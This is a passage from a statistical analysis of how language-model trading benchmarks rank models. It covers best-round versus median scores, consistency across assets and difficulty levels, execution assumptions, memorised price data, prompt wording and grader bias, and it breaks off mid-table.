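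*Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) tests 13 models on writing programs that simulate a given trading strategy. The score is the average error in figures such as profit and drawdown, compared with a correct program, so lower is better. The three strategies are buying and selling Microsoft shares at set times, trading Coca-Cola against Pepsi when their prices drift apart (pairs trading), and using Microsoft shares to offset the risk of options (hedging). Each strategy has five rounds, and the benchmark keeps the best of up to three attempts in each round. If no attempt works, the model gets the error of a program that repeats the starting values.

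| Model | Pairs trading, average | Pairs trading, best round | Hedging, average | Hedging, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 52 | 4,596 | 1,014 |
| GPT-5.2 | 107 | 48 | 1,370 | 1,365 |
| Qwen3-Max | 408,991,461 | 100 | 329,700 | 1,088 |

In pairs trading, Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.2 on the average but loses on the best round, and in hedging the reverse is true. Qwen3-Max has by far the worst average in pairs trading, with an error of about 409 million, but its best round has an error of only 100. A single round with an error of about two billion would produce this average even if the other four were all close to 100.

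Medians would show whether Qwen3-Max usually fails or failed only once, but neither the paper nor AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, the public leaderboard, gives the results of individual rounds. The published figures only limit the possible values. If the best of five errors is $b$ and their mean is $M$, the two smallest errors are at least $b$ and the other three are at least the median, so the median lies between $b$ and

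$$b+\frac{5(M-b)}{3}$$

Qwen3-Max's median in pairs trading could therefore be anything from 100 to 682 million. For GPT-5.2 the range is 48 to 146, which leaves open whether its median is better than Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini's median is 52, because an average equal to the best round means that all five errors were the same. (That is surprising, since the paper describes the rounds as using different data.)

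The best round is a poor basis for a ranking because it depends on how much a model's scores vary as well as on how good they are. For normally distributed scores, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, so the more erratic of two equally good models tends to rank higher. The best score also tends to improve with extra runs, so comparing models with different numbers of runs is unfair. Best-of-several scores are useful when the user can identify the best answer, for example by running each program against a set of tests. In Market-Bench, identifying the best round requires the correct program, which would make the model's program unnecessary.

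Ranking by the worst result has similar problems. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of summarising measurements of models' internal activity over texts of different lengths. For one measurement, rankings by the mean or median had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the default ranking, but the ranking by the minimum had a correlation of -0.31.

Averaging also distorts the rankings in Market-Bench. Amazon's Nova Premier never produced a working program for pairs trading, but the substitute error of 133 put it fourth of 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose programs ran in all five rounds, came seventh with an average error of 193. The overall ranking averages raw errors from all three strategies, so hedging, with errors in the thousands, has the most influence on most models' totals. Grok 4 comes first in that ranking, but averaging each model's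 places on the three strategies would put Gemini 3 Pro first and Grok 4 in a tie for fourth with two Claude models. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the unscaled errors make it hard to compare strategies and suggest using relative errors in future work.

### Matching medians and means in AlphaForgeBench

Zhang and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order by median as by mean, and conclude that outliers don't distort the ranking. Their appendix contains box plots of the results on the 633 questions for every model and asset, with a line marking the median and a box covering the middle half of the results.

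The conclusion is reasonable within limits. If Gemini 3 Pro led only because a few of its strategies earned enormous profits, its mean would be high but its median would be ordinary. This is unlikely, because the models rank in the same order by median as by mean. The check is most useful for the Calmar ratio, because extreme values can easily distort its mean, but the paper shows the medians only as lines in a chart and doesn't list their values.

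Other kinds of error affect medians and means alike. Both come from the same questions and the same seven price histories, so if many of the questions happen to suit Gemini 3 Pro, its median and mean will both be too high. Two medians can also be in the right order by chance, just as two means can. The gap of 0.010 between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than its standard error, and finding their medians in the same order is only weak support for it, because the medians and means share most of their noise.

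The appendix also describes the models' distributions as "largely non-overlapping", which doesn't fit the published figures. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 rank first and last by Sharpe ratio, but if the results were roughly normal, a random result from Gemini 3 Pro would beat a random one from DeepSeek V3.2 only about 62% of the time.

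## Ranking again on other assets, periods and trading conditions

The AlphaForgeBench rankings average each metric over the same seven assets. A model can lead such an average by winning narrowly on all seven, or by winning by a large margin on one and losing on the rest. Only the first pattern gives much reason to expect a win on an eighth asset. The existing backtest scores are enough to distinguish these patterns. Testing other periods or trading costs requires new backtests, and also new answers from the models if they trade step by step.

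### The procedure

The steps are the same for assets, years, school subjects and levels of difficulty.

1. Choose the subsets before seeing any results, and decide how much each counts in the overall average.
2. Rank the models within each subset, and calculate Kendall's tau between each of these rankings and the overall one.
3. Leave out one subset at a time and rank the models on the rest. Then leave out groups of similar subsets, such as all the cryptocurrencies.
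4. For each pair of models that changes order, test whether the gap between them really differs between the subsets.
5. If the claim is about assets in general, treat the assets as a sample. Calculate one gap per asset and take the standard error from how much these gaps vary.

When the same questions recur in every subset, as they do when each program trades on every asset, the test in step 4 can use paired differences. For models $A$ and $B$ on assets 1 and 2, the estimate is

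$$D=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\Big[(s_{A,q,1}-s_{B,q,1})-(s_{A,q,2}-s_{B,q,2})\Big]$$

The evaluator calculates its standard error from the spread of the terms in square brackets. When the subsets contain different questions, as they do when grouped by difficulty, the evaluator calculates the two gaps separately and adds their variances.

Comparing the significance of a model's lead on two assets is no substitute for testing the difference between the leads. On Apple shares, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok 4.1 Fast by 0.071 on the Sharpe ratio, about 2.3 standard errors in a rough unpaired calculation. On Alphabet it leads by 0.040, or 1.3 standard errors. Only the Apple lead is significant, but the two leads differ by just 0.7 standard errors, so there is no real evidence that Claude's advantage is larger on Apple.

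### AlphaForgeBench on each asset

Zhang and colleagues write that the "model ranking is preserved across all seven assets". The table shows each model's rank by Sharpe ratio on the 633 real-world questions, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model | Overall | Bitcoin | Ether | Apple | Alphabet | Microsoft | Nvidia | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
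| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 2= | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 2= | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Tau with the overall ranking | | 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The full ranking repeats only on Bitcoin. On Tesla, Grok 4.1 Fast rises from fourth to second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from third to fifth. On Apple, DeepSeek V3.2 rises from last to fourth.

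The appendix gives a looser version of the claim, in which Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are roughly equal, as are GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. This version holds on four assets but fails on Apple, where DeepSeek V3.2 ranks above Grok 4.1 Fast, and on Nvidia and Tesla, where Grok 4.1 Fast ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The claim is right about the leaders. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest Sharpe ratio on every asset, and its lead over the next model exceeds two standard errors on every asset except Apple, where it is 1.7 standard errors. DeepSeek V3.2 has the lowest drawdown and volatility on all seven assets.

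Most of the reversals lower in the ranking look like noise. Grok 4.1 Fast leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Tesla by 0.029, or 1.2 standard errors. On the 270 constructed questions, which use the same Tesla prices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead again, by 0.547 to 0.485 at temperature zero. The gap between these two models differs by 2.6 standard errors between Apple and Tesla, but that is the largest difference among 21 pairs of assets and wouldn't be significant after Holm's correction.

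The gap between two models can also vary in size without changing direction. Gemini 3 Pro leads DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.043 on Microsoft and by 0.211 on Alphabet, and the two leads differ by about five standard errors. Someone choosing between these models by Sharpe ratio would pick Gemini 3 Pro on both stocks, but the benefit would be larger on Alphabet.

### Leaving out one asset at a time

Leaving out any one of the seven assets doesn't change the overall order, and ranking on only the five stocks or only the two cryptocurrencies gives the same order. This looks much more stable than the table of places, but each leave-one-out average uses six of the seven assets in the full average. Leaving out one asset can reveal a ranking that depends entirely on that asset, but it gives little evidence about how the models would rank on new assets.

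If both Apple and Alphabet are left out, Grok 4.1 Fast passes Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apple alone accounts for about three quarters of Claude's overall lead over Grok. The models' Sharpe ratios are far higher on these two stocks than on the others (Claude's is 0.757 on Apple and 0.142 on Microsoft), and the gaps between models tend to be larger too. Averaging raw scores therefore gives the two stocks more influence than the others, even though all assets are weighted equally. Averaging each model's ranks across assets prevents this, and here it gives the published order.

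### Seven assets are not seven independent tests

Suppose six models were equally good and chance alone ranked them on each asset. If the seven rankings were independent, the probability that one model would lead all of them is

$$6\times\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^7=\frac{1}{46{,}656}$$

For two independent assets, the chance is 1 in 6. If all the stocks shared one ranking and the two cryptocurrencies shared another, coming first seven times would be no more surprising than coming first on two independent assets.

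Results on AlphaForgeBench's seven assets are related in at least two ways. Every program trades all seven, so an unusually good program for one question raises a model's results on all of them. The price data also cover the same five years for every asset, and large technology stocks and cryptocurrencies often rise and fall together. A strategy that happened to suit those years could therefore do well on most of the assets.

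The design effect gives a rough idea of how much evidence correlated assets provide. If the chance errors in the gap between two models have a correlation of 0.5 between assets, the design effect for seven assets is 4, so they provide about as much evidence as 7/4, or 1.75, independent assets. The relevant correlation is between the errors in the gaps, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between the assets' prices.

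The next table shows the results of step 5 for neighbouring models in the ranking, assuming the seven assets are an independent random sample. Its average gaps differ slightly from those in the overall table because they come from the published figures for each asset.

| Pair | Assets on which the first model leads | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 0.061 | 0.037 to 0.086 |
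| Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4, with one tie | 0.008 | -0.001 to 0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 0.013 | -0.017 to 0.043 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0.021 | 0.014 to 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 0.014 | -0.016 to 0.043 |

Grok 4.1 Fast beats GPT-5.2 by similar amounts on all seven assets, but its lead is less certain to hold on new questions. In the earlier test, which treated the questions as the sample, the gap was only 1.5 standard errors. Comparing assets can't reveal this uncertainty because every asset uses the same 633 questions. If those questions happen to suit Grok 4.1 Fast, it will lead on all seven assets. An evaluator who wants to generalise to both new questions and new assets can cluster by both, as with requests and market paths.

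Even that calculation would treat the assets as a random sample, although the researchers chose them, and it would leave the period fixed. Ranking the models separately in each calendar year would show whether one good year produced most of a model's lead. But the seven assets share each year's market conditions, so the yearly rankings would provide about five independent observations at most.

### Rankings by difficulty

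The models' ranking changes much more between difficulty levels than between assets. The table gives the Sharpe ratios on the three levels of constructed questions at temperature zero.

| Model | Every rule and number given | Some numbers missing | Only a goal given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.561 | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.545 | 0.604 | 0.734 |
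| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.532 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.532 | 0.401 | 0.331 |

DeepSeek V3.2 ranks first when the request gives every rule and last when it gives only a goal. The two rankings have a tau of -0.07, so they agree no better than unrelated rankings would. The same reversal appears at a temperature of 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translating rules into code and designing a strategy are separate abilities. The published averages clearly support a difference between the levels. Gemini 3 Pro leads DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.405, about 13 standard errors, when only a goal is given. On fully specified questions, DeepSeek leads by only 0.016, a third of a standard error. The two gaps differ by nearly eight standard errors. It is safer to conclude that the models are about equal at following rules and that Gemini is much better when they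 have to invent the rules.

A paired test might find DeepSeek's small lead significant, since the models should be writing nearly the same programs. But a significant lead wouldn't show that DeepSeek translates rules better. A fully specified strategy has one correct set of trades, so a program with a higher Sharpe ratio than the correct one contains a mistake that happened to raise the ratio. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models score within 0.002 of each other, which could mean that their programs follow the rules and DeepSeek's sometimes don't. DeepSeek's programs also failed most often, in 90 of 1,350 attempts on all the constructed questions at temperature zero. Gemini 3 Flash had 78 failures, and no other model had more than eight. If the averages leave out failed programs, DeepSeek's average covers a slightly different set of questions.

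The Sharpe ratio is also a poor measure of how difficult a subset is. Averaged over the models, it is 0.851 on the easy fully specified questions, 0.253 on the medium ones and 0.533 on the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some medium questions contain rules that are hard to translate. A simpler explanation is that those rules earn less money even when translated perfectly. Comparing each program's trades with those of a correct program would distinguish between these explanations. Market-Bench scores its models in a similar way.

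When two models swap places between subsets, their overall ranking depends on the mix of questions. Here, DeepSeek V3.2 would pass Gemini 3 Pro only if fully specified questions had more than 95% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two levels. An evaluator of school science could do the same calculation for physics and biology. For a reader whose questions are nearly all of one kind, the ranking for that kind is more useful than the overall one.

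### Changing how orders are carried out

A backtest also depends on assumptions about when each order goes through and at what price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested whether these assumptions change the ranking of 12 trading policies. Seven were simple rules, such as buying and holding or following momentum. For the other five, a language model gave each asset a signal between -1 and 1, and shared code converted the signals into trades.

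The policies traded two artificial assets in calm markets, volatile markets and markets with sudden jumps. Ten random seeds set the market paths, and every policy traded the same paths under six sets of trading conditions. The main test had 2,160 runs of 12 decisions each. Another 302 runs measured how much the language models' answers varied.

All six settings charged a commission of 0.01% and a basic price penalty of 0.02%. They differed in how long an order waited, how much of the market's trading volume it could use, the spread between buying and selling prices, and how far the order moved the price. The last column gives the tau in volatile markets between the Sharpe ranking under each setting and the ranking under near-ideal conditions.

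| Setting | Delay in price steps | Largest share of volume | Spread | Price-impact coefficient | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 | |
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 0.20% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Long delay | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Low volume limit | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.30 | 0.52 |

A tau of 0.21 means that 26 of the 66 pairs of policies changed order. Simple rules took the top five places under near-ideal conditions, but language models took four of those places under the default setting, with GLM-5 rising from sixth to first. An evaluator could have reported that simple rules beat language models, or the opposite, depending on a setting that many papers don't discuss.

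Xue doesn't conclude that either group trades better, because the scores were too close. The top five Sharpe ratios under the default setting ranged from 9.06 to 9.59, each with a 95% interval extending about two points on either side. The ratios are so large because they annualize 12 simulated returns. The tau is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.52. This overlaps slightly with the interval for calm markets, where the estimate was 0.82 and the interval was 0.48 to 0.94.

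The default and low-limit settings turned out to be effectively identical, so comparing them gives some indication of the noise. The simulated accounts held only $100,000, too little for any simple rule's order to reach either volume limit, and 11 of the 12 policies had the same results under both settings. The tau still differed by 0.06, equivalent to two pairs changing order, because one language model gave new answers. A fuller check would rank the policies under one setting on two separate sets of seeds. If those rankings also had a tau near 0.2, the change of setting would explain little of the reordering.

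Rankings by total return changed less between the near-ideal and default settings than rankings by Sharpe ratio. Tau was 0.97 in calm markets, 0.70 in volatile ones and 0.61 in markets with jumps, compared with 0.82, 0.21 and 0.52 for the Sharpe ratio. Total return depends on a portfolio's final value, while the Sharpe ratio also depends on the standard deviation of its returns, which is hard to estimate from only 12 returns. Delaying an order by one step can make a portfolio miss a large rise or fall, which may change the standard deviation a lot even if the final value hardly changes.

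The low agreement seems to occur mainly in small, short tests. With a fixed set of 11 policies in volatile markets, tau rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.71 with three or five and 0.85 with ten, although the intervals were wide and overlapped. Tau changed less regularly as the test got longer. With nine policies, it was 0.44 for 12 decisions, 0.83 for 30, 0.39 for 60 and 0.89 for 120. On real prices of eight exchange-traded funds and Bitcoin, the seven simple rules kept most of their order, with taus between 0.71 and 0.90.

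How often a policy trades explains part of the reordering. When Xue divided the policies into three groups by how much they traded, tau in volatile markets was 0.67 within each group but 0.21 for all 12 policies together. However, each group contained only four policies, and a policy's own trading costs and share of completed orders explained less than 2% of its change in rank or its loss of return. Researchers therefore have to rerun the whole test under the new conditions instead of just subtracting an estimated cost from each score.

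Changed conditions can also alter a language model's decisions. If an order fails on day 3, the model starts day 4 with a different portfolio. In a test of nine policies, including two that used language models, replaying the old decisions under the default setting gave a ranking with a tau of 0.56 against the near-ideal ranking. When the policies made new decisions under the default setting, tau was 0.44. Part of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

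These results bear on AlphaForgeBench, whose paper gives the transaction cost as 0.1% in one place and zero in another. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out price slippage, arguing that a uniform model of it would add uncertainty without making the comparison fairer. But in Xue's experiment the same delay or cost affected some strategies more than others, so even uniform conditions can change a ranking. The typical number of trades in AlphaForgeBench is similar for all six models, at 100 to 200 over five years, so costs probably wouldn't reorder the table drastically. At 0.1% per trade, though, three extra trades a year would lower a strategy's annual return by 0.3 percentage points, which is the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Running the backtests at both costs would show whether the ranking changes, and wouldn't need any new answers from the models.

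### Longer periods and more shares

Many tests of trading systems built on language models have covered only a few well-known stocks over a few months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list one test that used three stocks for three months and another that used five for six months. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, to see whether the reported advantages last, and applied it to two such systems, FinMem and FinAgent.

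The first test covered four stocks, Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, from October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which earlier work had reported success. The second covered the same stocks from 2004, or the earliest available date, to the start of 2024. The third used broader selections, drawn in each period from the companies then in the S&P 500, including some that later left the stock exchange. One selection took five random stocks per period, 91 in total, and another took stocks that had recently risen, 84 in total.

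| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months | -0.34 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Tesla, long period | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix, six months | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| Netflix, long period | 0.62 | 0.29 | -0.51 |
| 91 randomly chosen stocks | 0.32 | -0.25 | 0.09 |
| 84 stocks with recent rises | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The figures are Sharpe ratios, and the six-month results use GPT-4o-mini as the language model. On Tesla, both systems easily beat buying and holding over six months, but all three were nearly equal over the long period. On the broader selections, buying and holding ranked first of the three and FinMem last. ARIMA, a simple statistical forecasting method, also beat both systems on these selections.

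Even the original results were hard to reproduce. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla in those six months was 2.68, but Li and colleagues got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o.

The choice of stocks matters as much as the length of the test. Tesla and Amazon are famous partly because their prices rose so much, so picking them afterwards uses knowledge of the future. This raises the returns of any strategy that mostly holds the stock, including buy-and-hold. Choosing from a list that existed at the start of each period removes that advantage and makes the stocks closer to the random sample that step 5 assumes.

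The ranking still depends on the metric. On the 84 stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent had an average annual return of 14.0%, compared with 9.9% from buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower.

Paired t-tests comparing each system with buying and holding gave p-values from 0.000003 to 0.012 on the two broad selections in the table and a third selection of low-volatility stocks. On the four original stocks over the long period, only three of the eight comparisons were significant. If the tests treated each stock and year as independent, the p-values are too low, because stocks in the same year share a market. The direction of the result is more convincing, because buying and holding had the higher Sharpe ratio on all three selections.

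Li and colleagues also split the results by market conditions. They called a year a bull market if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, a bear market if it fell by at least 20%, and a sideways market otherwise. Buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull markets and -0.28 in bear markets. FinAgent had 0.12 and -0.38, and FinMem had -0.19 and -0.97. The three rank in the same order in both markets. Li and colleagues conclude that FinAgent and FinMem are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when they fall.

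The second half of that conclusion rests on little evidence. Between 2004 and 2023, the index clearly met the definition of a bear market only in 2008, and 2022 was borderline. Adding more stocks from 2008 would make the result for that crash more precise but would not help much in predicting how the systems would rank in another crash.

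## When a stable ranking does not show ability

A ranking can pass all the earlier checks and still put the wrong model first. Running a test again or adding questions reduces random error, which sometimes helps a model and sometimes hurts it, but does not remove constant error, which helps the same model every time.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose the average score of model $m$ is

$$\bar{s}_m=\theta_m+b_m+\varepsilon_m$$

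where $\theta_m$ is the score that its ability deserves, $b_m$ is the constant error and $\varepsilon_m$ is the random error. The expected gap between models A and B is then

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

More data shrinks $\varepsilon_m$ but doesn't affect the second bracket. Only the difference between the two constant errors matters, so a grader that gives every model five extra points doesn't change the ranking.

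Suppose model B is one point better than model A, but the wording of the prompt gives A three extra points, so A has an expected lead of two points. If the standard error of the gap is 4 points with 100 questions, A comes first 69% of the time. With 2,500 questions, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and A comes first more than 99% of the time. The p-value gets smaller and repeated rankings agree more closely, although the ranking is wrong.

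What counts as an error depends on the claim. The three points are part of the result if an evaluator claims only that A scores higher with this prompt, but the evaluator has to rule them out before claiming that A is better at the task.

### Memorised data

A model that remembers how prices moved can trade them well without any skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero. In a backtest on 2022 prices, the model could benefit from its memory in every run.

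The risk is smaller in AlphaForgeBench, because each model writes a general rule before it receives any prices, and the same rule trades all seven assets. The price tables include dates, so a program could contain an instruction to buy just before a known rise, but anyone reading the code would find it. The effect of less specific information from training would be harder to detect. For example, a model whose training data showed that technology shares did well in these years might write strategies that stay invested.

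Researchers can prevent recall by hiding what the data are. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents futures data with all names and dates removed. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Each row used 178 numerical features to describe one contract on one day. The agents had to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for volatility.

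In the first part of the study, four Claude models each answered ten prompts five times. The prompts ranged from a complete recipe to little more than a request for a high score. The score was the rank correlation between an agent's predictions and the real results. With the complete recipe, the four models' median scores lay between 0.105 and 0.115, and the choice of model explained only 18% of the variation between runs. Over the three prompts that left the most to the agent, the medians were further apart, at 0.134 for Fable 5.1, 0.124 for Opus 5.5, 0.116 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.108 for Haiku 4.5. None of the differences on single prompts stayed significant after Holm's correction.

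In the second part, agents bet a virtual $10 on their own predictions over four rounds, each covering about a year of data. With the same prompts, Opus 5.5 agents gained 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. None beat the platform's own benchmark model, which gained 28.2%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only gap between models that remained significant after the correction. Most of it came from better predictions, since if agents had bet everything in every round, Opus 5.5 would still have gained 19.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.3%.

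So two models can differ widely even when neither sees names or dates. But Bencsik and colleagues didn't test a version with the names left in, so their study can't show whether hiding them changes the order. They also didn't test whether a model could recognise a period from the features alone. The order wasn't settled within the study either. Fable 5.1 had the highest median with the freest prompts, but in a separate betting experiment it gained 7.3%, compared with 10.1% for Opus 5.5 and 8.9% for Sonnet 5, and these results were too close to tell the models apart.

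To measure the effect on a ranking, an evaluator needs each model to trade the same period both with names and blind. Wang built this into rta-bench-1, a benchmark of American shares. The blind version replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescales prices to start at 100. The part of A's lead over B that depends on the names is

$$(s_{A,\text{named}}-s_{A,\text{blind}})-(s_{B,\text{named}}-s_{B,\text{blind}})$$

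If model A leads by six points when company names are shown and by one point when they are hidden, five points of its lead depend on the names. Some of that may be legitimate, since the model can also use a name to identify a company as a bank or an airline. Testing on prices from after every model's training period avoids this ambiguity, though the available periods are short.

### Prompts and agent software

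A shared prompt can still favor one model, because wording that happens to suit that model helps it on every question. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless attribute differences in performance on AlphaForgeBench "solely to model capabilities" because every model gets the same prompt.

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much the wording of prompts can change the ranking of six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. A popular leaderboard scores each model with a single prompt per task. The researchers had language models write about 40 reasonable alternatives for each of 11 tasks. When bge-large had its best prompts and the others kept their usual ones, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model had its best prompts and the others had their worst, any of the six could come first, including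 the one that normally came last.

The second result is an upper bound on how far prompts could distort the ranking, since no leaderboard would choose prompts that way. The models are small and don't write text, so the size of the effect may differ for the models in trading benchmarks. But a single sentence can change how a trading agent behaves. In Wang's tests, an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut GPT-5.6 Luna's average share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. If only some models follow such an instruction closely, a ranking by drawdown partly measures how well models follow instructions.

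To check this, the evaluator can have several prompts written, preferably by different people, and give every prompt to every model. The evaluator can then test whether the gap between two models varies across prompts, as with assets. A lead that holds under every wording is unlikely to come from any one wording.

When models run as agents, a stable ranking may also reflect the software that feeds each model its data, runs its tools and decides when it gets another turn. Bencsik and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the same modelling tasks in a plain environment and on their betting platform. Accuracy was 0.027 in both with a simple recipe that adds up selected features. With LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, it was 0.030 in the plain environment and 0.024 on the platform. All 16 agents in the platform group mentioned the time remaining, and several simplified their models to finish.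 The platform differed in its deadline, tools and scoring rule, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these lowered the LightGBM accuracy.

The software can also affect models unequally. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a bet. In one experiment, the agents that didn't bet had ended their turn while still building their models, and nothing restarted them. Missed rounds account for 4.8 of the 18.1 points between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for 3.6 of the 9.1 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Software that prompted idle agents to continue might have removed this part of each gap. It is relevant to someone who plans to use that exact platform, but it isn't evidence about which model predicts markets better.

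Bencsik and colleagues also cite two studies on this question. One combined four agent designs with five language models and found that the design mattered more than the model. The other ran two models in three coding programs and found that token use differed by up to a factor of forty. The second result does not measure performance, and in the betting experiments token use had almost no correlation with an agent's return (0.08).

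An evaluator can expose this kind of error by running every model in at least two programs. It makes sense to include one that no competing company wrote, because a company may have trained its model to work with its own software.

### Who writes and grades the questions

GPT-5.2, one of the six ranked models, worded the questions in AlphaForgeBench and also influenced their content. For the real-world set, it had instructions to replace signals that the backtest couldn't use, such as data on waiting orders, with technical indicators. The test therefore depends partly on what GPT-5.2 considers a sensible replacement.

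GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the real-world questions and last on the constructed ones, so it had no obvious advantage. It might still have ranked lower on questions by another author.

To find out, an evaluator can have several models, and some people, write equal numbers of questions. Suppose A and B each write half.

| | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 70 | 62 |
| B's score | 66 | 64 |
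| A's lead | 4 | -2 |

Model A leads model B by four points on the questions A wrote and trails by two on the questions B wrote, so changing which model writes the questions moves the gap by six points. A difference in difficulty between the two halves wouldn't produce this pattern if it affected both models equally. If A had written all the questions, adding more would have confirmed its four-point lead.

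A biased grader can also produce a stable ranking that does not reflect ability. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and it may give higher scores to long answers or to a style like its own. Grading each answer ten times averages out the judge's inconsistency but not this bias. *TraderBench*, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, avoids judges on trading tasks by scoring only the results, such as returns and drawdown. This removes the judge's noise, but a scoring formula can also favour one style of trading.

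To check a judge for bias, people can grade a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator then compares the judge's average error across models. Overall agreement isn't enough, because a judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers is still biased if the other 5% all favour one model.

### A habit that happens to pay

In a rising market, a strategy can earn money just by staying invested. A regression separates this market exposure from skill:

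$$r_t-r_f=\alpha+\beta\,(m_t-r_f)+e_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the strategy's return on day $t$, $m_t$ is the market's and $r_f$ is the risk-free rate. Beta ($\beta$) measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain, and $e_t$ is the remaining daily variation.

Wang ran this kind of regression on 91 runs by six models, with extra terms for company size, growth stocks and recent winners. The agents traded 56 large American companies in the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 or the rally of 2026. No run had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was -2.3% a year, with an interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. The alpha of a single run had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so one run is weak evidence, but the average across runs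 is not evidence of skill either.

The table shows how exposure can change the order. It gives average returns from the blind runs.

| Model | Return in 2026 | Beta in 2026 | Return in 2022 | Beta in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.59 | 0.4% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | 0.35 | -3.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | 0.59 | -5.3% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 0.70 | -8.4% | 0.46 |
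| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 0.23 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6% | 0.19 | -1.6% | 0.25 |

Haiku 5.5 ranks fifth in the rising market and first in the falling one. Its beta of 0.01 in 2022 means its portfolio hardly moved with a market that lost 18.6%. The rankings in the two markets have a tau of only 0.07. Some of the reordering is noise, because each Claude model had one blind run per period and two runs with different seeds differed by 5.2 points on average.

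Market exposure doesn't explain every good result. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which trains a language model to select trading signals, reports betas between 0.12 and 0.24 in four groups of Chinese and American shares. Its alphas ranged from 32.0% to 59.7% a year and were significant in all four groups. Exposure this low can't account for such returns, but the regression doesn't rule out other constant errors, such as the model's memory of the period.

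### Exposure in AlphaForgeBench

In AlphaForgeBench, models with higher returns also tended to have higher volatility. Differences in exposure would produce the same pattern in a rising market. The table shows each model's average annual return divided by its average volatility on the real-world questions. The ratios and the last column are calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues published and don't appear in the paper.

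| Model | Return ÷ volatility | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio if exposure explained everything |
|---|---|---|---|
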